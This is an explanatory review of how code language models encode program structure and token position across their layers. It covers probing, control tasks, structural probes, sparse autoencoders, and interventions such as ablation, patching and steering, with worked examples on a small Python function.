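# How code language models represent program structure across their layers, and how training data shapes it

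## What is structure in code, and what are a model's layers?

A code model is a language model trained entirely or mostly on source code. Programmers use such models to complete, repair, translate and explain programs. The model turns each fragment of program text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises that vector in a fixed series of steps called layers. The revised vectors contain a good deal of information about the program's structure, such as how deeply a line is nested or which construct a word belongs to, even though most code models train on plain text with no structure marked in it. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to find out which kinds of structure the vectors contain, in which layers those kinds appear, and how much they depend on the training text.

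### One small function

This Python function adds up a list of prices:

```python
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        s = s + p
    return s
```

Leaving aside line breaks and indentation, a Python interpreter cuts it into 21 tokens: `def`, `total`, an opening bracket and so on. Take the `s` just after the equals sign in the fourth line. Its structure looks like this:

| Kind of structure | For this `s` |
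|---|---|
| Token position | 17th of 21 |
| Position within the line | third |
| Indentation depth | 2 |
| Bracket depth | 0 (only `prices` in the first line sits inside brackets) |
| Syntax tree | left side of an addition, inside an assignment, inside a loop |
| Data flow | value comes from `s = 0` on the first pass, from the previous pass after that |
| Variable scope | the name belongs to `total` |
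| Type | a number: an integer at first, perhaps a decimal later |

A reader infers that `s` is a number from the 0 and the plus sign, because the code doesn't declare its type. Scope also depends on the language's rules. In Python, `p` is still available after the loop ends, but in Java a variable declared in the loop's header would not be.

The syntax tree (abstract syntax tree, or AST) is what a parser builds from the program. In the definition that Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, gives, its internal nodes are grammatical constructs such as loops and assignments, and its leaves are the smallest units of the source text. Slightly simplified, the tree for `total` is:

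```
function definition
├─ def  total
├─ parameters:  ( prices )
├─ :
└─ block
   ├─ assignment:  s = 0
   ├─ for statement
   │  ├─ for  p  in  prices  :
   │  └─ block
   │     └─ assignment:  s = (addition: s + p)
   └─ return statement:  return s
```

Two tokens can be close together in the text but far apart in the tree. The `0` and the `for` are neighbours in the text, but the path between them in the tree has four steps, up through the assignment and the block and down into the loop. `for` and `in` have a word between them in the text but are only two steps apart in the tree. Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022), in *What Do They Capture?*, build on this tree distance, because the number of steps between every pair of tokens is enough to rebuild the tree.

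Data flow is a different graph over the same program, and it shows where each value comes from. In *GraphCodeBERT* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2020), every occurrence of a variable is a node, and an edge runs from one occurrence to another if the second gets its value from the first. *GraphCodeBERT* extracts this graph from the syntax tree. For an assignment `x = expr`, it draws an edge to `x` from every variable in `expr`. In `total`, the returned `s` gets its value from the assignment in the loop, or from `s = 0` if the list is empty. The four occurrences of `s` share a name but hold different values, so data flow can't be determined from variable names alone.

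### What the model receives

Most code models get none of this as input, only a sequence of tokens that differ from the interpreter's. Their tokenizers typically use byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges frequent neighbours into longer fragments. A closing bracket, a colon and the line break after them may become one token, while a rarer name is split into several. Li, Deng and Nie (2025), in *TokDrift*, give the example of `.factorial`, which one tokenizer splits into `.factor` and `ial`. Adding a space after the dot doesn't affect the program's behaviour, but it changes the split to `.` and ` factorial`, and the model's translation of the program changes from wrong to right.

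Such mismatches are common. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) found that punctuation characters in code end in the middle of a longer token at least 50% of the time for every tokenizer tested except Gemma's, where the rate is about 17%. How much harm this does is less clear. Li and colleagues rewrote programs without changing their meaning, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct switched between a correct and an incorrect answer in 6.09% of the affected cases, and in up to 60% under a single rule. Some of those rules change the casing of names, which is itself a clue for the model, so their effects can't be attributed to token boundaries alone. The spacing rules isolate token boundaries better, though oddly spaced code is also rarer. The broadest spacing rule, which adds a space after nearly every operator, lowered DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's accuracy on Java inputs by about five percentage points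 and had almost no effect on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Meister trained 1.27-billion-parameter models that differed only in their tokenizer. The share of tree leaves whose boundaries matched token boundaries had a correlation of 0.61 with scores on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, but only 0.16 with how well the models predicted code in general. Meister attributes the MBPP result to how the tokenizers handle line breaks.

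Whitespace sometimes changes a program's structure. Indenting `return s` by four more spaces puts it inside the loop, so the function stops after the first price. This changes the syntax tree without changing any words, so a model predicting what follows has to infer the difference from a whitespace token.

### From tokens to layers

Nearly all current code models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how transformers work in a way that suits questions about layers.

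The model first looks up a stored vector, called an embedding, for each token. All four occurrences of `s` start from the same vector if the tokenizer produces the same token each time. The layers then have to make these vectors differ. Each layer has two parts.

Attention moves information between tokens. Several attention heads work in parallel, and for token $i$ each head computes

$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j, \qquad o_i = W_O\, r_i$$

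Here $x_j$ is the current vector of token $j$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices, and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. The head computes a query vector from $x_i$ and a key vector from each $x_j$, then takes the dot product of the query with each key. The softmax function turns these scores into the weights, which are positive and add up to one. If a head gives the final `s` a high weight on the `s` that the loop assigns, it copies information about the earlier `s` into the final one's vector. The second part of the layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each token's vector separately.

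Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds to it:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} o_i, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \mathrm{MLP}(x_i)$$

This running sum at one token position is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the token's hidden state. Elhage and colleagues point out that what a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. So if a probe (a small classifier trained on hidden states) detects a property at layer 20, layer 3 may have added it. This description is slightly simplified because it omits a rescaling step called layer normalisation. GraphCodeBERT applies that step after every addition, so its stream is not a pure sum.

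After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every entry in its vocabulary. In a model that predicts the next token, the vector at `return` should give `s` a high score. A transformer with no layers could use only the current token, so it would predict whatever most often follows `return`. Training rewards only better predictions, so any trace of the syntax tree in the hidden states is there because it helped with prediction or as a by-product of something that did.

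Models differ a lot in how many layers they have. CodeBERT has 12. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists 24 layers with vectors of 896 numbers for the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model, and 64 layers with vectors of 5,120 numbers for the largest. Larger models don't always have more layers, since the 3-billion-parameter version has 36 and the 7-billion one has 28. Layer 12 is therefore the last layer of CodeBERT but less than a fifth of the way through the largest Qwen2.5-Coder model.

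### Reading both ways or left to right

Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) trained CodeBERT on two tasks. In the first, they masked 15% of the tokens in a function and its documentation, and the model had to predict them from the text on both sides. In the second, it had to spot tokens that a simpler model had swapped in. Code Llama (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) and Qwen2.5-Coder work from left to right, using a causal mask that sets every attention weight on a later token to zero.

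This limits what a hidden state can contain. At the `s` of `s = 0`, CodeBERT's vector can reflect the later loop that updates the variable. Code Llama's vector there depends only on `def total(prices):` and the `s` itself, so it can at most contain a prediction of the rest. The two models' vectors at that token are therefore not directly comparable, even if the models were trained on the same data.

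Many left-to-right models are also trained on infilling, which weakens the contrast somewhat. For the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Code Llama, Rozière and colleagues cut nine in ten of the eligible training documents into a beginning, a middle and an end, moved the middle to the back, and trained the model to predict it. The mask stays in place, but the model can use text that follows the gap in the file. Because of the reordering, a token's index in the sequence no longer matches its place in the program.

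### How position gets in

Attention on its own does not account for the order of tokens. According to *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025), a model that attends in both directions cannot take the order of its input into account unless it has another source of position information. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT solve this by adding a position vector to each token's embedding. GPT-style models did the same for a time with learned vectors, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). Adding these vectors to the embeddings puts position information in the residual stream from the start.

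Code Llama and Qwen2.5-Coder use rotary encoding, which adds nothing to the stream. Inside each attention head it rotates the query at position $m$ and the key at position $n$ by angles proportional to $m$ and $n$. With $R$ for the rotation, the score becomes

$$\langle R(m)\,q,\; R(n)\,k\rangle = q^{\top} R(n-m)\,k$$

and only the difference between the positions survives. If `total` moved 100 lines down a file, the rotation would treat the pairs of tokens inside it exactly as before. Both teams raised the constant that sets the rotation speeds from 10,000 to 1,000,000 for long inputs, a change that, in Rozière and colleagues' account, also reduces the bias towards nearby tokens.

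A model that encodes only relative distance can still get absolute position from the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, while the tenth can attend to ten tokens. If all scores were equal, the first token would get a weight of 1 at the first position and 1/10 at the tenth, so its weight would be a rough indicator of position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured how much absolute position explains attention scores beyond what relative distance explains. They found significant traces of absolute position in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, mostly within the first 25 tokens. When they removed the mask, between 9% and 35% of the effect remained, which they attribute to position-dependent content in the residual stream. This split is approximate because removing the mask from a trained model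 changes all its activations. They also tested the models on Wikipedia text, not code.

The mask seems to be a weak substitute for a positional encoding. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) trained models that had only the mask on data with a positional bias, and the models learned the bias only when it favoured the start of the sequence. Finding out which position patterns code models learn from the mask and positional encodings requires studying trained models.

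### Corpus, objective and test input

Code corpora mix programming languages. CodeBERT's covers six, with 2.1 million documented functions and 6.4 million undocumented ones. Qwen2.5-Coder's covers 92, and *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) counts 619 after filters that, among other things, remove files of more than 100,000 lines as probable data or generated code. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that Hugging Face has since released a third version of The Stack from a new crawl of GitHub. These corpora also contain natural language throughout. Keywords are mostly English, and *From Where Words Come* (2026) notes that other human languages appear in comments and docstrings.

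Developers also add prose on purpose. Code Llama's mixture was 85% code, 8% text about code and 7% other text, and Qwen2.5-Coder's was 70% code, 20% text and 10% mathematics. Hui and colleagues chose the Qwen2.5-Coder ratio because it did best overall, but the all-code mixture was slightly ahead on the two coding scores they list (49.8 and 40.3 against 48.3 and 38.3). These percentages also leave out much of the text the models learned from, because both families started from general language models, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, that had already been trained on text.

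*Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) cites earlier work that found 70% of GitHub files to be clones. It also finds that the full history of a typical project holds the equivalent of 19 copies of its current code. Removing exact duplicates doesn't reduce this number, because every version differs a little, but grouping near-identical files brings it down to about two. *The Stack* (2022) found near-deduplication important for competitive results. Duplication is also a concern for anyone studying hidden states, because a test program may have a near copy in the training data.

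The training corpus, the training objective (the task the model practises) and the test input (the programs researchers feed in afterwards) can each change what a study finds in a layer. For example, Karmakar and Robbes (2021), in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, tested four models on Java methods. Java marks blocks with braces, so their results may not carry over to Python, which marks them with indentation. When Li and colleagues added spaces, they changed only the test input.

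The effects of corpus and objective are hard to separate. GraphCodeBERT and CodeBERT both draw on the same collection of functions, CodeSearchNet, but GraphCodeBERT also takes the data-flow graph as input and is trained to predict its edges, so an advantage over CodeBERT is little evidence about the choice of corpus. Feng and colleagues varied the ingredients of CodeBERT mostly one at a time and scored each version on finding code from a plain-language query, where 1 is perfect. With the masked-token task, a model trained from scratch scored 0.700 and one that started from RoBERTa, a model of ordinary text, scored 0.755, which is a corpus effect inherited through the starting weights. Switching to the replaced-token task gave 0.723, but this changed the data as well as the objective, because the masked-token task used only documented functions and the replaced-token task also used undocumented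 ones.

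## How can researchers tell what a layer contains?

The most common method is to train a probe to predict a property, such as the type of a variable, from one layer's hidden states. If the probe does well on new programs, the hidden states contain information about the property in some form. But high accuracy is easy to get and easy to overinterpret, so researchers have added checks and alternative methods.

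### One probe per layer

A linear probe turns a hidden state $h$ into a probability for each class:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

The matrix $A$ has one row of weights per class. The probe takes the dot product of each row with $h$, adds that class's constant from $b$, and converts the scores into probabilities. Code Llama 7B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a probe for eight types has 32,768 weights and eight constants. Training adjusts only these numbers and keeps the model frozen, because otherwise the model could learn the property while the probe is being trained.

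Researchers train a separate probe on each layer and plot accuracy against depth to see where a property becomes readable. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, did this for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with short Python programs whose result is a single digit. They recorded the hidden state of the prompt's last token after each of the 28 layers and trained one classifier per layer, with ten classes for the digits and an eleventh for "no single digit". No program appeared in both the training and the test data. At the best layer, the probes were right 95.7% of the time on value-tracking tasks and 72.2% on tasks involving function calls. Across 16 models and six kinds of program, accuracy averaged 20% to 72% over the first 15% of the layers and 44% to 98% at the best layer.

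A rising curve like this suggests that the layers compute the property, while a flat curve may mean that the property was present from the start. In *What, Where, and How*, a 2026 paper on code models, probes for 24 constructs that have their own keywords scored between 97.6% and 99.7% at all 28 layers of a Qwen model. A keyword such as `while` identifies the construct, so these probes may not have needed anything the layers computed. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) likewise found that a program's language could be read from almost every layer of three models.

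### Checking a probe against random labels

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes measuring this with a control task, in which every word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. For example, `total` might always be class 3 and `prices` always class 7. A probe can only get these labels right by recognising the word and remembering its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

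They tried this on parts of speech in English, using hidden states from ELMo, an older recurrent language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's 0.1-point lead on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo contains anything the linear probe missed. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy to 97.2% on the real task and 80.6% on the control. Dropout, the usual way to limit probes at the time, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

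The range of selectivity depends on the number of classes. With eight equally common classes, guessing is right one time in eight, or 12.5%:

| Real task | Control task | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5% | 87.5 |
| 90% | 12.5% | 77.5 |
| 90% | 60% | 30 |
| 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 |

Selectivity can't exceed 87.5 points if the control probe does no better than guessing, and the maximum drops to 40 if the control probe reaches 60% accuracy by memorising. A selectivity of 30 may therefore come from a very accurate probe, so selectivity is hard to interpret without the control accuracy.

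The design of the control also matters. In *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) gave every occurrence its own random label, because their programs use randomised names that a probe couldn't memorise anyway. Control accuracy therefore stays near 12.5%, the chance level for eight classes, and selectivity is accuracy minus a constant. Their top selectivity score of 91 is above the maximum of 87.5 that this allows, so at least that figure can't be right as printed, unless the control probe did worse than guessing.

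In code, a probe can have high selectivity even if the representation doesn't encode the property being tested. Programmers tend to call integers `count` and strings `name`, so a probe for types can predict them from variable names. This raises accuracy on the real task but not on the control task, which increases selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation really encodes the property, which is too strong a conclusion for code.

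Selectivity can also be misleadingly low. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.48% on a random part-of-speech task, less than 20 points below its score on the real task, although it had been the most selective method in a different test. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. A hidden state normally contains the identity of its token, which makes labels attached to words easier to learn.

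A probe can also score well by relying on position, and this shortcut needs a different control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed states along a model's written reasoning, where success varied with position. Its control therefore gave all states at the same position the same random label. Subtracting the control's score from the probe's score leaves the part that position doesn't explain. The same control would suit probes for bracket and indentation depth in code, since the first token of a file is nearly always at depth 0.

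### Names, token positions and the choice of layer

Researchers can test more directly whether a probe relies on surface cues by changing those cues. Gorgone and Carcassi gave variables names that contradicted their types, and most of their probes got worse. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) replaced names with neutral ones and also trained classifiers on the program text alone. If a probe can't beat such a classifier, its accuracy isn't evidence that the model adds anything to what the text already provides.

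Probe results can depend as much on the token probed as on the layer. Vasson and colleagues edited programs to remove a particular behavior from a variable, such as accumulating a total, and checked whether a probe scored the original program above the edited one. Across five models, it did so 49.5% to 59.4% of the time at the variable's own name, where chance is 50%, and 79.0% to 91.5% of the time at the end of the statement. In `s = s + p`, a left-to-right model processes the first `s` before the expression that determines its new value. Probing only at that token would wrongly suggest that the model represents almost nothing about the update, because the information becomes available a few tokens later.

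Tokenizers can also interfere with probing. Gorgone and Carcassi found that their setup had split the marker where they probed Code Llama into four tokens, and fixing this improved their results.

Picking the best layer after seeing the scores biases its score upward. Suppose 28 probes all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the test set has 400 programs. Each score has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the highest of the 28 would be about 55% on average if the errors were independent. In practice, all the probes are tested on the same programs, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller, but the location of the peak can still be due to chance. Gorgone and Carcassi chose the peak layer on separate validation data, and Vasson and colleagues fixed four layers per model in advance. *Derivational Probing* (2025) uses an "expected layer", which measures how information builds up over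 successive layers, instead of a single peak.

Even without noise, which layer scores best depends on the measure. For parts of speech in ELMo, Hewitt and Liang got slightly higher accuracy from the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but clearly higher selectivity from the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to access in the first layer. Researchers who locate a property in a particular layer should therefore report the measure they used and its value at every layer.

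### Testing for a whole tree

A linear probe assigns a label to each token, but a tree consists of relations between tokens. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the distances between hidden states match the distances in a tree. Their probe is a matrix $B$, trained so that

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \approx d_T(i,j)$$

where $d_T(i,j)$ is the number of steps between tokens $i$ and $j$ in the tree. Training minimises the total error over all pairs in each sentence $s$ of length $n_s$:

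$$\min_B \sum_s \frac{1}{n_s^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\,d_T(i,j) - \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\,\right|$$

The same $B$ has to work for every sentence, so it can't be tailored to one tree.

Take the expression `s + p`, with a simplified tree in which the plus sign is the parent of both variables. The plus sign is one step from each variable, and the variables are two steps from each other. Suppose each hidden state has three numbers, and $B$ keeps the first two and discards the third:

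| Token | $h$ | $Bh$ |
|---|---|---|
| `+` | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0) |
| `s` | (1, 0, 2) | (1, 0) |
| `p` | (0, 1, 9) | (0, 1) |

The squared distance from `+` to either variable is $1^2 = 1$, and between `s` and `p` it is $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. All three distances match those in the tree, and the third number in $h$ can still hold other information.

Without squaring, the distance between `s` and `p` would be about 1.41 instead of 2. Ordinary distances could fit this tree if the three points lay on a line with `+` in the middle. But if `+` had a third child, that child would have to lie directly opposite both `s` and `p`, which is impossible. PAIR, a Google research group, showed that squared distances can fit any tree, because each edge can have its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. In the fuller syntax tree of `s + p`, the addition is a separate node and all three tokens are its children,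 so each token is two steps from the other two. The points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) fit those distances between tokens.

A second version of the probe predicts a token's depth, which is its distance from the root. Researchers train a matrix $B$ so that the squared length of $Bh$ equals this depth. In the example, the depth is 0 for `+` and 1 for each variable.

Hewitt and Manning rebuilt the syntax trees of English news sentences by linking words so that the total predicted distance was as small as possible. Layer 15 of BERT-large, a model that reads in both directions, gave 82.5% of the correct links. Linking each word to the next gave 48.9%, and passing ELMo's context-free word vectors through an untrained network gave 59.8%, so the gain from training is roughly 23 points. Mapping the hidden states to more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further improvement, although they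 had 768 or 1,024, so the tree seems to take up a small part of the space.

According to *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024), the method's distances are designed to capture whether a link exists, but not its type or direction. Even correct distances might therefore not distinguish a loop from a conditional with the same shape. Tokenization is another difficulty for code. When a tokenizer splits a word, researchers average the pieces' vectors, as in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025). That works for `.factorial`, but averaging can't separate a bracket, a colon and a line break that share one token.

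### Looking for features without naming them first

Probes only find properties that someone thought to test. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a dictionary of features from the hidden states, and people then try to work out what each feature responds to. An encoder turns the hidden state into feature values $z$, and a decoder rebuilds the hidden state from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

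ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature adds to the rebuilt state. Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. A common alternative drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest values. The dictionary can have many more entries than the hidden state has numbers, as long as few are active at once. Researchers hope that each active feature then corresponds to a single concept, which is usually not true of individual numbers in a hidden state.

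Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review large comparisons in which SAEs failed to beat simple methods at detecting concepts chosen in advance. This is expected, because an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts nobody had specified. A linear probe is therefore the better default for a known property such as bracket depth.

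Researchers can't easily check whether an SAE has found the right features when nobody knows what those features are. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, avoided this problem by training two-layer transformers on artificial languages with known rules. One language consisted of correctly matched brackets of two types, and another of arithmetic expressions with the operator first, where a generator has to track how many more expressions are needed. The models produced valid strings more than 99% of the time, so they must have handled these quantities somehow.

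The SAEs found matching features. One was active on brackets at depth 11 or more, with a correlation of 0.92 between its activity and that description. Another was active when exactly one more expression was needed, with a correlation of 0.97.

These results depended heavily on training settings. Menon and colleagues replaced the first layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how often the bracket model still produced valid strings. SAEs that kept the $k$ largest values averaged 49% without normalisation but 0.06% when both inputs and reconstructions were normalised. With the penalty $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, the average was close to zero under every normalisation. If one SAE finds no depth feature, the cause may be its training settings rather than the model.

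The features also had little effect on the models' output. Menon and colleagues fixed the "one more expression" feature at its maximum, zero and minus its maximum. In the four examples they list, the model still generated the 4, 1, 2 or 8 expressions that the input required. A feature for adjectives in a small artificial English had no visible effect either. The models probably still used the count, since their output was valid, but they may have stored it in several features or in a direction that the SAE missed. When Menon and colleagues added a training term that rewards effects on the output, features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs did change what the model wrote, but the method found no such features for brackets or arithmetic.

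### Changing the hidden state

A probe can read a property from a layer even if the model doesn't use that property. The probe may pick up information that remains in the residual stream but that no later layer needs, or it may rely on something that merely correlates with the property. Researchers have to intervene in the model's computation to find out what it uses.

Ablation removes something and measures what changes. If $\hat{w}$ is a probe's direction, scaled to length 1, then

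$$\tilde{h} = h - (\hat{w}^{\top}h)\,\hat{w}$$

removes that direction from the hidden state and leaves the rest alone. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes earlier work by Elazar and colleagues that used this kind of removal to estimate how much a model relies on what a probe reads. For SAE features, the researcher subtracts each chosen feature's value times its decoder direction.

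Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied this to a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a general language model. They ranked SAE features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer responded to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, while removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1%. Some of this difference arises because they selected the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. When they chose features on half the data and tested on the other half, the gap narrowed, with shared features flipping 12.2% of answers and probe-only features flipping 8.5%.

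Researchers need to remove random features as a control, because removing almost anything can do some damage. If removing a feature has no effect, the result is ambiguous, because the model may hold the same information in another direction or at another token.

Activation patching copies a hidden state, or the output of one component, from one run of the model into another. Chen and colleagues used it to compare what a probe can read with what the model can use. They took the hidden state from a prompt containing a program and a question, inserted it into a run with only the question, and let the remaining layers produce an answer. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, when both methods succeeded, the probe first found the correct answer an average of 10.7 layers earlier than patching did, or about 38% of the model's depth.

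Part of this gap may arise because the patched run doesn't include the program, while in a normal run the later layers can still attend to the code and get missing information from it. Early probes that are right by chance would also widen the gap, though Chen and colleagues report that their main findings held when they required correct answers at two or three layers in a row.

They also patched single components between pairs of equivalent programs, one with a loop and one with the same steps written out. Copying the MLP outputs of layers 25 and 26 from the loop version closed 82.6% of the gap in the correct answer's score and fixed 13 of 70 wrong answers. An MLP output from an unrelated program closed 29.5% of the gap and fixed none of the wrong answers, so part of the 82.6% was not specific to the matching program.

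Steering adds a direction instead of removing one:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \lambda\hat{w}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. If $\hat{w}$ comes from a probe for integers, for example, the model should become more likely to treat a variable as an integer. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested such probe directions in six sizes of Pythia, a family of general language models with public training checkpoints. From training step 1,000 onwards, probes read the target variable almost perfectly at every size. Yet in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering along random directions. In four others, all early in training, it pushed the answer the wrong way. Xun changed only one layer along one direction, so the models may still use the variable by a route that the probe didn't find.

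## How do the layers encode position?

A token's position can be described by its index in the whole input, its column within the line, or its line number within the file. Researchers have mapped how many language models represent the index and how a few represent the column. Nearly all of these were general models, often tested on prose, so there is little direct evidence about code models.

### Separating position from content

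Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, isolate position by averaging. They run $C$ sequences of $T$ tokens each through a model and record the hidden state $h_{c,t}$ of token $t$ in sequence $c$ at one layer. They then split it into four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

$$\mu = \frac{1}{CT}\sum_{c,t} h_{c,t}, \qquad \mathrm{pos}_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c h_{c,t} - \mu, \qquad \mathrm{ctx}_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_{c,t} - \mu$$

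The global mean $\mu$ is the average state over all positions and sequences. The vector $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average state at position $t$ minus $\mu$, and the $T$ position vectors form the positional basis. The context mean $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average state in sequence $c$ minus $\mu$. The residual is what remains of a state after subtracting $\mu$, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ and $\mathrm{ctx}_c$.

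Suppose two programs have three tokens each, and every hidden state is a single number:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Program B | 4 | 10 | 13 | 9 |
| Average | 3 | 7 | 11 | 7 |

The global mean is 7, the positional basis is −4, 0 and 4, and the context means are −2 and 2. For the second token of program B, these add up to 7 + 0 + 2 = 9. The actual value is 10, so the residual is 1.

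Song and Zhong measure the size of the positional basis with the relative norm, which is the largest singular value of the positional vectors divided by that of the hidden states after subtracting $\mu$. The largest singular value is the combined length of a set of vectors along the direction where that length is greatest. The example has only one direction, so each singular value is the square root of a sum of squares. Counting each positional value once per program gives a relative norm of $\sqrt{64}/\sqrt{92}$, or about 0.83.

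### A smooth curve, large in some models and small in others

Song and Zhong applied the method to GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2. In all four models, the positional vectors change gradually from one token to the next. They form a continuous curve, often a spiral, when plotted along their two main directions. The curve takes up about 9 to 12 dimensions on average, although GPT-2's hidden states have 768 and Llama 2's have 4,096.

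To quantify the smoothness, they put the cosine similarities between all pairs of positional vectors into a grid $G$ and break it down into waves, much as image compression does with pixels. In GPT-2, the ten lowest frequencies along each side of the grid hold more than 99% of the energy. They also prove that smoothness leads to few dimensions:

$$\frac{1}{T}\left\lVert G - F_kB(F_kB)^{\top}\right\rVert \le \frac{6}{(8k)^m}\left\lVert\Delta^{(m,m)}\tilde{G}\right\rVert_{\max}$$

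Here $F_k$ contains the $k$ slowest waves, $B$ mixes them, and $\tilde{G}$ is the grid $G$ extended by mirror images. The last factor measures how abruptly $\tilde{G}$ changes, using differences of order $m$. If the grid is smooth, this factor is small and a few slow waves are enough to approximate $G$.

The size of the positional basis varies much more than its shape. The table gives the relative norm averaged over layers. For GPT-2, BERT and BLOOM, the figures for code are averages of the layer values that Song and Zhong list:

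| Model | How position enters | Web text | GitHub code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | vectors added to the embeddings | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| BERT | vectors added to the embeddings | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| BLOOM | distance penalty in attention | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Llama 2 7B | rotary encoding | 0.14 | 0.21 |

On Wikipedia text, Llama 2's relative norm is only 0.07. Its three figures (0.21, 0.14 and 0.07) come from the same weights tested on different text, so they don't show that training on code makes a model attend more to position. In the other three models, the relative norm was lower on code than on web text.

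Llama 2's numbers are also hard to interpret because a single direction accounts for almost the entire size of its positional basis in most of the listed layers after the embeddings. The relative norm mostly reflects that direction, so we can learn little about the finer curve by comparing the norm across datasets.

The relative norm at each layer shows where models gain and lose positional information. GPT-2 starts at almost 1 because its position vectors are much larger than the averages of its token vectors. On web text, its relative norm is still 0.97 at layer 8 and drops to 0.08 at the last layer. On code, it has already fallen to 0.49 by layer 8. BLOOM and Llama 2, which add no position vectors, start at 0.04 or less, and attention builds their positional basis in the early layers. A small circuit that completes docstrings relies on position derived from the causal mask.

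Smoothness helps explain why many attention heads give more weight to nearby tokens. If the positional part of a head's score is highest at the token's own position, neighbouring positions also score highly. In over 43% of GPT-2's heads, the positional part peaks at the token itself for more than 80% of positions. For code models, the closest evidence comes from Wan and colleagues, who measured how much each CodeBERT head's attention pattern varies with the content of Python programs. Low variability indicates that a head attends mainly by position. The balance between position and content differs across heads and layers.

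Song and Zhong also report that the positional basis is nearly perpendicular to the context means, which would let a model process position and topic separately. This holds well for GPT-2, where the average cosine similarity is about 0.05. The evidence is weaker for Llama 2, the model that Code Llama started from, where the similarity is 0.19 to 0.32, above the random baseline of about 0.1.

### Training on addition breaks the curve

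The curve stays smooth even when the test input changes greatly. GPT-2 was trained on web text, but on GitHub code the ten lowest frequencies still hold 99.5% of the energy. For BLOOM, the share is 95.6% even on random tokens. The curve therefore seems to depend mostly on the trained weights.

Song and Zhong trained a transformer with four layers on nothing but sums written as `a+b=c`, one character per token. The numbers had 5 to 10 digits. The model got more than 99% of such sums right, but its grid of similarities had visible breaks, and the ten lowest frequencies held only about 50% of the energy. On shorter numbers it mostly failed:

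| Digits | Learned position vectors | Rotary encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.6% | 35.6% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 9.9% | 38.5% |

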